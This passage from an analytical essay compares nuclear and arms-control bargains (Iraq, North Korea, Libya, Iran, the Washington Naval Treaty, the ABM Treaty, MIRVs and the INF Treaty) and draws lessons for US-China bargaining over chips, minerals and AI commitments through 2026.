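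Meanwhile, North Korea was working on another route to the bomb, uranium enrichment. This process uses centrifuges to raise the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and it can be housed in buildings much harder to spot than a reactor. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but North Korea had also promised to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea first denied and later admitted having the programme, according to the Arms Control Association.

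How advanced the enrichment program was remains uncertain. In 2007 American intelligence agencies said they were less confident than before that North Korea had been building a large plant. But the underlying suspicion was sound, since in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges.

The agreement collapsed in about ten weeks. KEDO suspended oil shipments in November 2002. North Korea announced in December that it would restart the frozen facilities, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. North Korea extracted plutonium from the fuel that the IAEA had kept under seal and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

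The Bush administration's supporters argue that sending oil to North Korea while it secretly enriched uranium would have rewarded cheating. But the plutonium was much closer to becoming a bomb than the uranium, and the oil was the main thing North Korea was getting in return for freezing its plutonium program. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote in his memoir that he welcomed the enrichment evidence as a way to destroy the agreement. Washington might have saved the freeze by withholding something else while it demanded access to the enrichment sites, though nobody knows whether North Korea would have accepted.

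### Libya, 2003 to 2011

Libya's weapons programmes were only part of its dispute with the West. The UN had imposed sanctions after Libyan agents bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and the United States had broader sanctions of its own. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Iraq War Timeline* records that the UN suspended its sanctions in April 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects, and that secret talks with American officials began around then. Libya had therefore recently seen a concession bring the promised relief. According to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*, it became clear that Washington would also want Libya to end its nuclear and chemical programmes before the United States lifted its own sanctions.

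In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Libya's intelligence chief approached British intelligence about a deal. The talks moved slowly, and Libya continued to build up its nuclear programme in the first half of the year, according to a CIA assessment in the Wisconsin Project's timeline. In early October, American and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, to an Italian port. American and British experts first visited Libyan weapons sites later that month. On 19 December, Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

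Libya disarmed quickly. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of nuclear documents and equipment to Tennessee, and a ship took most of the rest in March. Libya crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs and sent its highly enriched reactor fuel to Russia. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and signed an agreement giving the IAEA wider inspection rights after its December 2003 declaration. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

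Within a few weeks of the announcement, American and British officials disagreed about why Libya had done this, according to a report by the Arms Control Association. Bolton had warned in April 2003 that Iraq's fate showed how much Libya could lose by pursuing its weapons programmes. A State Department spokesperson suggested that the interception of the centrifuge parts had influenced the decision, but a senior intelligence official said it had not prompted it, because the talks were already under way. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, stressed diplomacy. By 2005, President George W. Bush and other officials were crediting both the seizure and the hard line on Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005).

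The timing supports parts of each account. Sanctions best explain why Libya wanted a deal, since it had been negotiating since 1999. Martin Indyk, then a senior American diplomat, later said Libya had offered to surrender its weapons programmes at the outset of those talks. The coming war in Iraq may explain why Libya approached Britain in March 2003, but not why it made an offer four years earlier. The interception probably mattered most to how much Libya revealed. Until then, in October, Libya could talk about disarmament while importing centrifuges, but afterwards it could not credibly deny having an enrichment programme. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) likewise describes a decision that "evolved fitfully" rather than in response to one event.

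In February 2011 Libyans rebelled against Muammar Qaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain and France led air strikes that helped the rebels win. Rebels killed Qaddafi in October. Western governments could argue that the 2003 bargain had never promised to protect him against his own people, and that his forces had been about to attack the city of Benghazi. That distinction would not much reassure another ruler considering disarmament. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Ludovica Castelli's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* argues that such lessons have made other governments less willing to consider disarming voluntarily.

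It is less clear that keeping the programme would have saved Qaddafi. Libya had never assembled most of its centrifuges and was years away from a bomb. It had also hidden several hundred shells filled with mustard agent, which the government that replaced him declared, and these did not deter the air strikes. As Qaddafi prepared for a siege of Tripoli, the Ploughshares article welcomed the fact that he no longer had the means to make nuclear or chemical weapons, but other rulers could see this as the reason not to disarm.

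### Iran, 2015 to 2026

Iran's nuclear deal had the most precise limits of the four. Iran had been under UN sanctions since 2006, and American and European measures had sharply cut its oil sales since 2012. In July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent (a bomb usually needs about 90), to hold at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the form used in centrifuges, and to enrich with about 5,000 centrifuges. The main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

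The IAEA gained continuous monitoring of enrichment sites and could track uranium from the mine onwards. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a joint commission could require it to grant access within 24 days of the original request. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed thousands of centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled a reactor that could have produced plutonium.

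Until mid-2019, the IAEA reported each quarter that Iran was within the main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a reactor coolant, twice in 2016 and sent the excess abroad. Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. According to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, Republicans had long considered the deal too weak, and Trump's negotiators later objected to its expiry dates. Critics also complained that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. These objections concerned the deal's terms rather than Iran's compliance with them.

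Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade, then broke them in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant under a mountain. In early 2021 it began enriching to 20 per cent and ended the IAEA's additional inspection rights, and that April it reached 60 per cent. In 2022 it removed many of the monitoring cameras. Iran said the agreement allowed it to reduce its commitments if sanctions returned. The early steps were easy to reverse and gave the other parties time to offer something, but during the later ones Iran's engineers learned skills that no new agreement could remove.

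Under the deal's snapback clause, a participant could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use this clause even though it had left the deal, and most Council members rejected the attempt. No comparable mechanism could force Washington to restore sanctions relief it had withdrawn, so Iran could only respond by reducing its own compliance.

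Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, shortly before their power to do so expired. They had offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China called them invalid. American sanctions had already been in force for seven years, so the clause added less pressure than its designers had intended. Iran later declared its recent agreement on resuming inspections void.

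Iran also had new reasons to refuse inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection obligations, mainly because of old undeclared nuclear work. Israel attacked the next day, while the United States and Iran were negotiating, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on the 13th. The visit never took place, and the IAEA still does not know the facility's exact location.

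New talks in February 2026 also failed to prevent a war. American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites permanently and surrender its enriched uranium. i24NEWS cited reports that Iran was preparing to offer to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years and gradually dilute its stockpile, with inspections at every stage. On 26 February, KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reported that the Omani mediator saw "significant progress" and expected technical talks the following week. Two days later, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a new war.

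A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. According to US officials who read the draft to journalists, it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The two sides gave themselves 60 days to reach a full agreement. When the deadline passed on 17 August, they were further apart than in June, according to Arab News' *With 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal expiring, things remain deadlocked* (2026). Their main dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran demanded that ships use its designated route, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

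By mid-November, IAEA inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 war. The agency did not know what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. The missing information does not prove that Iran has a bomb programme, and the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites.

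Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Washington had met Iran's conditions. He also said he suspected that the IAEA wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). In any case, an inspector who established that the uranium had survived at a particular place would also identify a target. Trump had reason to look for one, since in late November he said he would bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain, if the fighting resumed, as Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens* reported.

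In early December, Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart talks. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, thought a deal was possible if Iran kept limited enrichment and reopened the strait. But Trump said he no longer wanted one, according to BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation*. A week earlier, he had told American troops that he was giving Iran every chance to make a deal. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said he was open to dialogue but complained that the United States had attacked three times during negotiations (The American Conservative's *Is Iran Diplomacy as Dead as It Looks?*).

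### Who broke the bargains

| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | North Korea, 1994–2002 | Libya, 2003–2011 | Iran, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and longer-range missiles | Freeze, then dismantle, the plutonium programme | Give up nuclear and chemical weapons work and longer-range missiles | Limit enrichment and plutonium production, mostly for 10 to 15 years |
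| Pressure | Defeat in war, a trade embargo, later the threat of invasion | Threat of UN sanctions and air strikes | Sanctions, fear of attack, interception of a shipment | Oil and financial sanctions, later air strikes and a blockade |
| Promised relief | Freedom to export oil | Fuel oil, two reactors, better relations | End of sanctions, normal relations | End of nuclear sanctions |
| Inspection | Access to any site, backed by the Security Council | Monitoring of frozen sites, full accounting later | American, British and international teams | Continuous monitoring of key sites and access to suspicious ones |
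| What the target did | Hid weapons and destroyed many secretly, obstructed inspectors | Kept the freeze but pursued enrichment | Gave up nearly everything | Kept the main limits until 2019, then broke them in steps |
| What the coercers did | Said disarmament would not end sanctions | Delivered oil and reactors late | Delivered relief, then helped overthrow the government | The United States restored sanctions in 2018 and attacked during talks |
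| End | Invasion | Collapse of the deal, then a nuclear test | Rebellion and foreign air strikes | Stalemate, with most sites closed to inspectors |

Cheating by the target contributed most clearly to the failures in Iraq and North Korea. Iraq's false declarations in 1991 gave inspectors good reason to doubt everything it said later, including things that were true. North Korea's enrichment work broke an important promise, even though it took place outside the frozen sites. The coercing states made both failures worse. Washington weakened Iraq's reward for honesty almost immediately, and it responded to North Korea's breach in one programme by ending the benefits for restraint in another.

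The United States committed the first decisive breach of the nuclear deal with Iran. Iran accumulated its 60 per cent enriched uranium after the US withdrawal, years before the main limits on enrichment would have ended. Had the deal survived, Iran might have waited for the limits to expire and then expanded its programme, as Republican critics feared. Iran is still responsible for its later breaches, especially its restrictions on inspectors, which made it harder to tell whether it was bargaining or preparing to build a bomb.

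Libya and Western governments each delivered most of what they had publicly promised. The bargain failed because political support for the assurance ended while Libya remained disarmed. Earlier sanctions relief over the Lockerbie bombing had made the 2003 promise believable, but it gave no indication of how Western governments would respond to a rebellion. Good drafting would be unlikely to solve this form of the assurance dilemma, since few democracies would promise never to act against a ruler whatever he did to his people.

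Changes of government in Washington also mattered. Clinton's agreement with North Korea and Barack Obama's with Iran both passed to Republican presidents whose advisers disliked them, and the Senate had approved neither as a treaty. Inspectors could confirm that a reactor was idle or a centrifuge was in storage, but they could not ensure that a new American president would keep the agreement. They were also most useful at known sites. A defector helped expose Iraq's biological weapons, and intelligence agencies, rather than the inspectors at the frozen reactors, uncovered North Korea's enrichment work.

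### How far the comparison reaches

Four cases are too few to show which kind of promise usually works, and they aren't independent. Qaddafi could see what happened to Saddam, North Korea commented on what happened to Qaddafi, and Iran could study all three. The United States led or joined the pressure in every case, so some of the pattern may reflect American politics rather than coercion in general. Like the sanctions records discussed earlier, this set of famous confrontations leaves out governments that gave in quietly.

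The sanctioned countries were much weaker than China, and all four bargains restricted them without placing similar limits on the United States. A rival of comparable strength would want limits on both sides and could punish a broken promise. Iran did find one strong form of counter-pressure in 2026, disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but the blockade and the mines hurt both sides without bringing an agreement.

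Weapons are also easier to count than AI capability. UNSCOM could count the missiles it destroyed, and the IAEA could measure the quantity and enrichment of uranium. Inspectors can count AI chips in a similar way, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, and a developer that deletes one copy of a model may have another. Iraq spent years failing to prove that it had destroyed physical bombs, even though inspectors could dig some of them up. A government that had deleted a forbidden model would have no physical remains to show inspectors.

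## Bargaining chips between near equals: 1922, 1972 and 1987

Unlike Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran, Japan in 1922 and the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1987 were strong enough to insist that the United States accept limits too. American negotiators therefore traded away bargaining chips: ships, interceptors and missiles that the United States was building or said it would build.

A weapon works as a bargaining chip only if the other side believes that its owner would deploy it if the talks failed and give it up if they succeeded. Convincing the other side of both is hard, because the officers, companies and legislators who make deployment likely tend to want to keep the weapon.

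### Battleships and Pacific bases, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building new battleships. Congress had ordered 16 capital ships, the largest class of warship, in 1916, and American industry could outbuild both rivals if Congress kept paying. In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to stop building. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told the delegates which ships their countries should scrap and proposed a fixed ratio between the remaining fleets. His list included 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction.

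Half-built ships made the threat of a naval race believable, but Congress was losing interest in paying for them. That May, the Senate had voted 74 to 0 to ask the president to seek naval cuts. Hughes was therefore trading the programme while it still had value. Japan had its own reasons to make a deal rather than wait for Congress to stop funding the ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that a naval race would have burdened Japan's economy heavily. The chief Japanese delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet.

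Hughes wanted a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, which would give Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Japan asked for 70 per cent. Naval planners on both sides expected a fleet to lose strength as it crossed the Pacific, so they thought this difference could decide a war. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. At 70 per cent, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

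Hughes could read some of Japan's instructions. The Black Chamber, a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. It deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. In a cable of 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates they could retreat to 65 per cent. As a last resort they could accept 60, but they should then seek limits on Pacific defences. Hughes held out for 60, and Japan accepted it in December.

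Codebreaking helped with the problem Fearon identified, because a government has reason to mislead its rival about its minimum but little reason to mislead its own delegates. Hughes could refuse 65 per cent without much fear of wrecking the talks, and so keep more of the gains from a deal. The advantage in tonnage was modest, though, since the difference between 60 and 65 per cent was 26,250 tons, less than one battleship.

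Hughes might have obtained 60 per cent anyway. In a telegram that November, published by the Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he cited a press statement in which Kato asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent". The codebreaking advantage also depended on secrecy, and Tokyo changed its codes after Yardley described the Black Chamber in a 1931 book that sold well in Japan.

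Kato overruled angry naval officers in his own delegation to accept the ratio. In return, as 1914-1918-online explains, he obtained Article XIX, which banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the American territories of Guam and the Philippines. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes agreed because he believed, rightly, that Congress would not pay for major bases there in peacetime. As late as 1939, after the ban had lapsed, the House of Representatives refused money to improve Guam's harbour. In exchange for the ratio, the United States had promised not to build bases it probably wouldn't have built anyway. Japan could not be sure of that, and the ban also protected it if Congress changed its mind.

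The ban left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) dismissed the argument over the ratio as "merely a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim. Still, Hughes may have made a reasonable trade, given what Congress was willing to fund.

The treaty had no inspectors. Governments had to tell each other when they started a replacement ship and how large it would be, and a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. This was enough to prevent large-scale cheating on battleships. It worked less well for cruisers, which were smaller, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their limit of 10,000 tons. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so much of the competition shifted to them until another treaty in 1930.

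American leverage weakened in the meantime because the United States built fewer ships than the treaties allowed. Kato, who had defended the bargain against his own navy, died in 1923, and officers who resented the ratio gained influence. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the treaty limits, but by then Japan wanted equality and had been expanding in China since 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

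### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty, 1972

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Such a defence can speed up an arms race, because the other side will build more missiles to get through it. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed an American system called Safeguard, with 12 planned sites. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified files to show that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw Safeguard partly as a chip to trade for limits on Soviet offensive missiles.

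Safeguard barely survived in the Senate. Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records that an amendment to stop spending on it failed 50–50 on 6 August 1969. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote anyway, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. A second amendment, which would have allowed research but no deployment, failed 49 to 51. In August 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against removing $322.2 million for additional sites. The Press' *Nixon Wins* (1970) reported that the administration told senators their approval was a necessary bargaining point in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow.

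This argument had some force. The State Department warned that if Congress rejected the next phase of Safeguard and Moscow concluded that the system was unlikely to go ahead, Moscow might lose almost all incentive to accept mutual ABM limits. But Soviet officials could also see from a majority of one or two votes how fragile the programme was.

In April 1970, American negotiators offered to limit each side's missile defences to its capital. The Soviet Union was already building such a defence around Moscow, and its delegates responded favourably. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that news of the Soviet response would leak and weaken the case for Safeguard in the Senate.

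The administration spent the next year trying to retreat from its offer. In March 1971 it proposed four American sites to protect missiles against one Soviet site to protect Moscow, which the Soviet delegates thought absurd. It later asked for three sites, then two. In August 1971, Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had already requested them from Congress and they put pressure on Moscow. His staff had estimated that four sites would save only about 10 American missiles from the worst attack they expected in 1979. In *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, Kissinger (1970) had told Nixon that even Bell Telephone Laboratories, the main contractor, had doubts about whether the system would work.

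The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defense sites each, one around the capital and one around a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. Critics attacked the unequal numbers, but the Soviet Union had been adding launchers and the United States had not.

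Safeguard probably helped to obtain this freeze. Moscow had wanted to settle ABM limits first, but in April 1971 it agreed to discuss offensive limits before an ABM agreement was complete. A Pentagon official later called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. But Moscow also had its own reasons to limit defences. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back plans to defend their capital, probably after recognising that a determined attack could overwhelm those defences. Washington seems to have gained little from the extra sites it kept requesting. Congress closed the single American site in 1976, soon after it began operating.

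Each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying with the treaty, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This worked for large, fixed objects. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew in order to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

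### The warheads nobody traded

The United States refused to trade a more valuable bargaining chip, its multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. It began testing them in August 1968, years before the Soviet Union did. One of the main reasons for building them was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest to check during testing, because satellites and radar could detect test flights but outsiders could not count the warheads inside a finished missile. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to propose a freeze covering missile launchers, defences and MIRVs, but Nixon did not allow it.

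Congress wanted a MIRV ban, however, so in April 1970 the administration proposed one that covered testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to reject. The Soviet counterproposal banned production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and fail in the talks. John McCloy, who chaired a presidential advisory committee, complained to Nixon that the inspection demand made the offer look unreasonable. He also doubted that Washington could negotiate a ban later if it separated MIRVs from the rest of the package.

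Moscow might not have accepted a better offer. Its own proposal would have stopped American deployment while letting Soviet engineers carry out the tests they still needed. But Nixon and Kissinger never seriously tried to find out whether it would accept one, because they thought MIRVs would keep the United States ahead. In June 1972, a White House letter put the American forces permitted under the new agreement at about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

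The lead did not last. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In March 1973 Kissinger warned that without limits on Soviet MIRVs, "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". Two months later he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides agreed in outline to allow each other 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, but they did not complete a treaty before Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, left office.

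### The missiles in Europe, 1979 to 2019

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. The United States had no similar missile in development and did not feel especially threatened, but West Germany did. In December 1979 NATO adopted a two-part plan. The United States would offer talks on missiles of this range, and if the talks failed, it would start deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries in 1983. That date gave the threat a deadline, which compellence usually needs.

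Formal talks began in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, recall that most analysts thought this "zero option" had no chance and that some of its supporters seemed to like it for that reason. In mid-1982 the two chief negotiators privately sketched a compromise on a walk in the woods. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and required the United States to give up the Pershing II. The plan met opposition in Washington and won no support in Moscow.

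The Soviet government hoped that huge anti-nuclear protests would stop the deployment without a deal. It offered to cut its warheads by 572, the number NATO planned to deploy, if NATO deployed none. But the five host governments kept to the plan, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In October he dropped the demand that an agreement compensate for British and French nuclear weapons. A year later he offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, keeping 100 launchers in Soviet Asia, and in July 1987 he gave up those too. But Moscow won one late concession when West Germany agreed to scrap its 72 shorter-range Pershing IA missiles.

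Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were and whatever warheads they carried. By the June 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The 1987 INF Treaty was the first to send American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's territory, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). They checked declared stocks, watched missiles being destroyed and made some visits at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage was almost identical to that of the banned SS-20. The Soviets revealed this only in the last weeks of the talks, and Bohlen and colleagues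 believe the similarity would have wrecked the treaty if the negotiators had not found a way to monitor the plant.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. By then the bargain was becoming less attractive to both sides. Russian officials complained from 2005 that other countries could build the missiles Russia had given up, and American officials later made the same complaint about China. From 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The inspection rights had expired, so neither side could demand a site visit to settle the matter. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

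### Deployments or Gorbachev?

Supporters of tough bargaining often credit the missiles for the 1987 treaty. Others credit Gorbachev, who thought military spending was damaging the Soviet economy and wanted better relations with the West so that he could reform his country.

The order of events partly supports both. By the end of 1984, before Gorbachev took power and while the missiles were still arriving, Moscow was quietly signalling that it would return to the talks. The protests had failed to stop NATO, so the deployments are a good explanation for this change. But the large concessions came only under Gorbachev. His predecessors had made no such offers in response to the same missiles, though the last of them, Konstantin Chernenko, died little more than a year after the first missiles arrived.

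Gorbachev's priorities also explain why he conceded so much. He accepted inspections that earlier Soviet governments had called spying, and he agreed to scrap the SS-23, a missile his own officials had insisted was too short-range for the treaty to cover. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for matching cuts. He might therefore have removed some SS-20s even if NATO had deployed nothing.

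The exact terms are harder to explain without the deployments. The Soviet Union never agreed to let the Pershing II stay. Its leaders seem to have feared that the missile could hit Moscow with little warning, although the United States said the range was too short. To get it removed, they had to accept the elimination of the whole category. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the talks would not have turned out as they did without the deployments, though they also give Gorbachev a very important role. Burns and Woodworth, two of the four authors, had served on the American delegation, so they had some reason to think well of its strategy. Still, the group's account fits the evidence better than either simple version. The missiles gave Gorbachev something to obtain in return, and his priorities made him willing to concede much more for it than his predecessors.

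Historians could still revise this judgement. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, described a debate over how much individual leaders mattered compared with ideas and material pressures, and expected new sources to change the answer.

### Weapons that find defenders

The table judges each American chip by whether Washington would probably have deployed it and whether it was willing to give it up.

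| American chip | Would it have deployed it? | Would it give it up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921 | Some of them | Yes | Limits on the British and Japanese fleets |
| Pacific fortifications, 1921 | Probably not | Yes | Helped Japan accept the lower ratio |
| Safeguard, 1969–72 | A few sites | Yes, after much delay | Limits on Soviet defences and a temporary freeze on launchers |
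| MIRVs, 1969–72 | Yes | No | Both sides deployed them |
| Missiles in Europe, 1979–87 | Yes | Yes | The Soviet Union scrapped its equivalent missiles |

The Pacific fortifications show that a bargaining chip can work even if its owner would never have built it, provided the other side is unsure of that. Such a bluff is difficult for a government that must publicly ask its legislature for money. By 1972 the Nixon administration had concluded that Congress would never fund the full Safeguard system and that even the four-site version drew support mainly as a bargaining chip. Critics can fairly say that the bargaining-chip argument helps governments get money for weapons that would not win approval on their merits. The argument also gives the other side a reason to wait for the next vote.

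A government that builds a weapon to trade it away usually makes a serious military case for it, but this creates supporters who then resist giving it up. In March 1971 Nixon worried that senators who had backed the Safeguard missile defence system would turn against the arms talks if an agreement stopped work on its sites. MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, are an even clearer example. The 1972 treaty barred the Soviet Union from building a nationwide missile defence, which weakened one of the main arguments for MIRVs, but the United States went on deploying them. American controls on AI chips, if they are meant for trading, could become hard to trade for the same reason.

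Reagan met similar resistance when Moscow accepted the zero option. Some American officials objected that Europe needed the missiles as a step between conventional war and an all-out nuclear exchange. Reagan overruled them. He had made the offer publicly six years earlier, and withdrawing it would have embarrassed him in front of the European governments that had taken political risks to host the missiles.

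In 1973 Kissinger urged a doubtful Pentagon to keep developing long-range cruise missiles, partly so that he would have something to trade. The armed forces came to value the missiles, which made them harder to trade away, and by 1976 disagreement over how to count them was one of the two main obstacles to a new arms treaty. The INF Treaty eventually eliminated the ground-launched version, but it did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the United States kept.

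## Chips, minerals and AI talks between the United States and China

Since 2022 the United States and China have restricted each other's access to chips and minerals, and since 2025 they have also traded some of those restrictions away. They have made four public commitments on AI since 2024. If either government made any of these commitments in return for concessions on chips or minerals, the order of events or the two governments' statements may show signs of it.

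| Date | Chips, minerals and tariffs | AI talks and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. | |
| May 2024 | | The two governments hold their first official AI talks, in Geneva. |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| December 2024 | Washington widens the chip controls. China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. | |
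| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths. Washington raises tariffs to 125 per cent and stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. | |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20. | |
| October–November 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi agree a truce in Busan, and China suspends several controls for a year. | |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government. | |
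| May 2026 | At a summit in Beijing, China promises to address mineral shortages. | The leaders agree to hold an AI dialogue. |
| September 2026 | At a summit in Washington, the leaders extend the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. | They establish the dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents. |
| 16–19 November 2026 | Washington restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. | In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, the leaders agree that humans must be involved in major military operations. |
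| 24 November 2026 | China extends its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. | |
| 25 November 2026 | Washington proposes a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, rising to 40 per cent if the truce fails. | |
| 30 November 2026 | China restricts exports of some advanced robots. Washington warns companies about doing business in China. | |

### From denial to bargaining

The US export controls of October 2022 aimed to deny China advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis from July 2025, calls the strategy "freeze-in-place" because Washington would hold China to a fixed level of chip while American developers moved on to better ones. Officials had traditionally been reluctant to restrict goods that a buyer could get elsewhere, but they gave this concern less weight under the new strategy.

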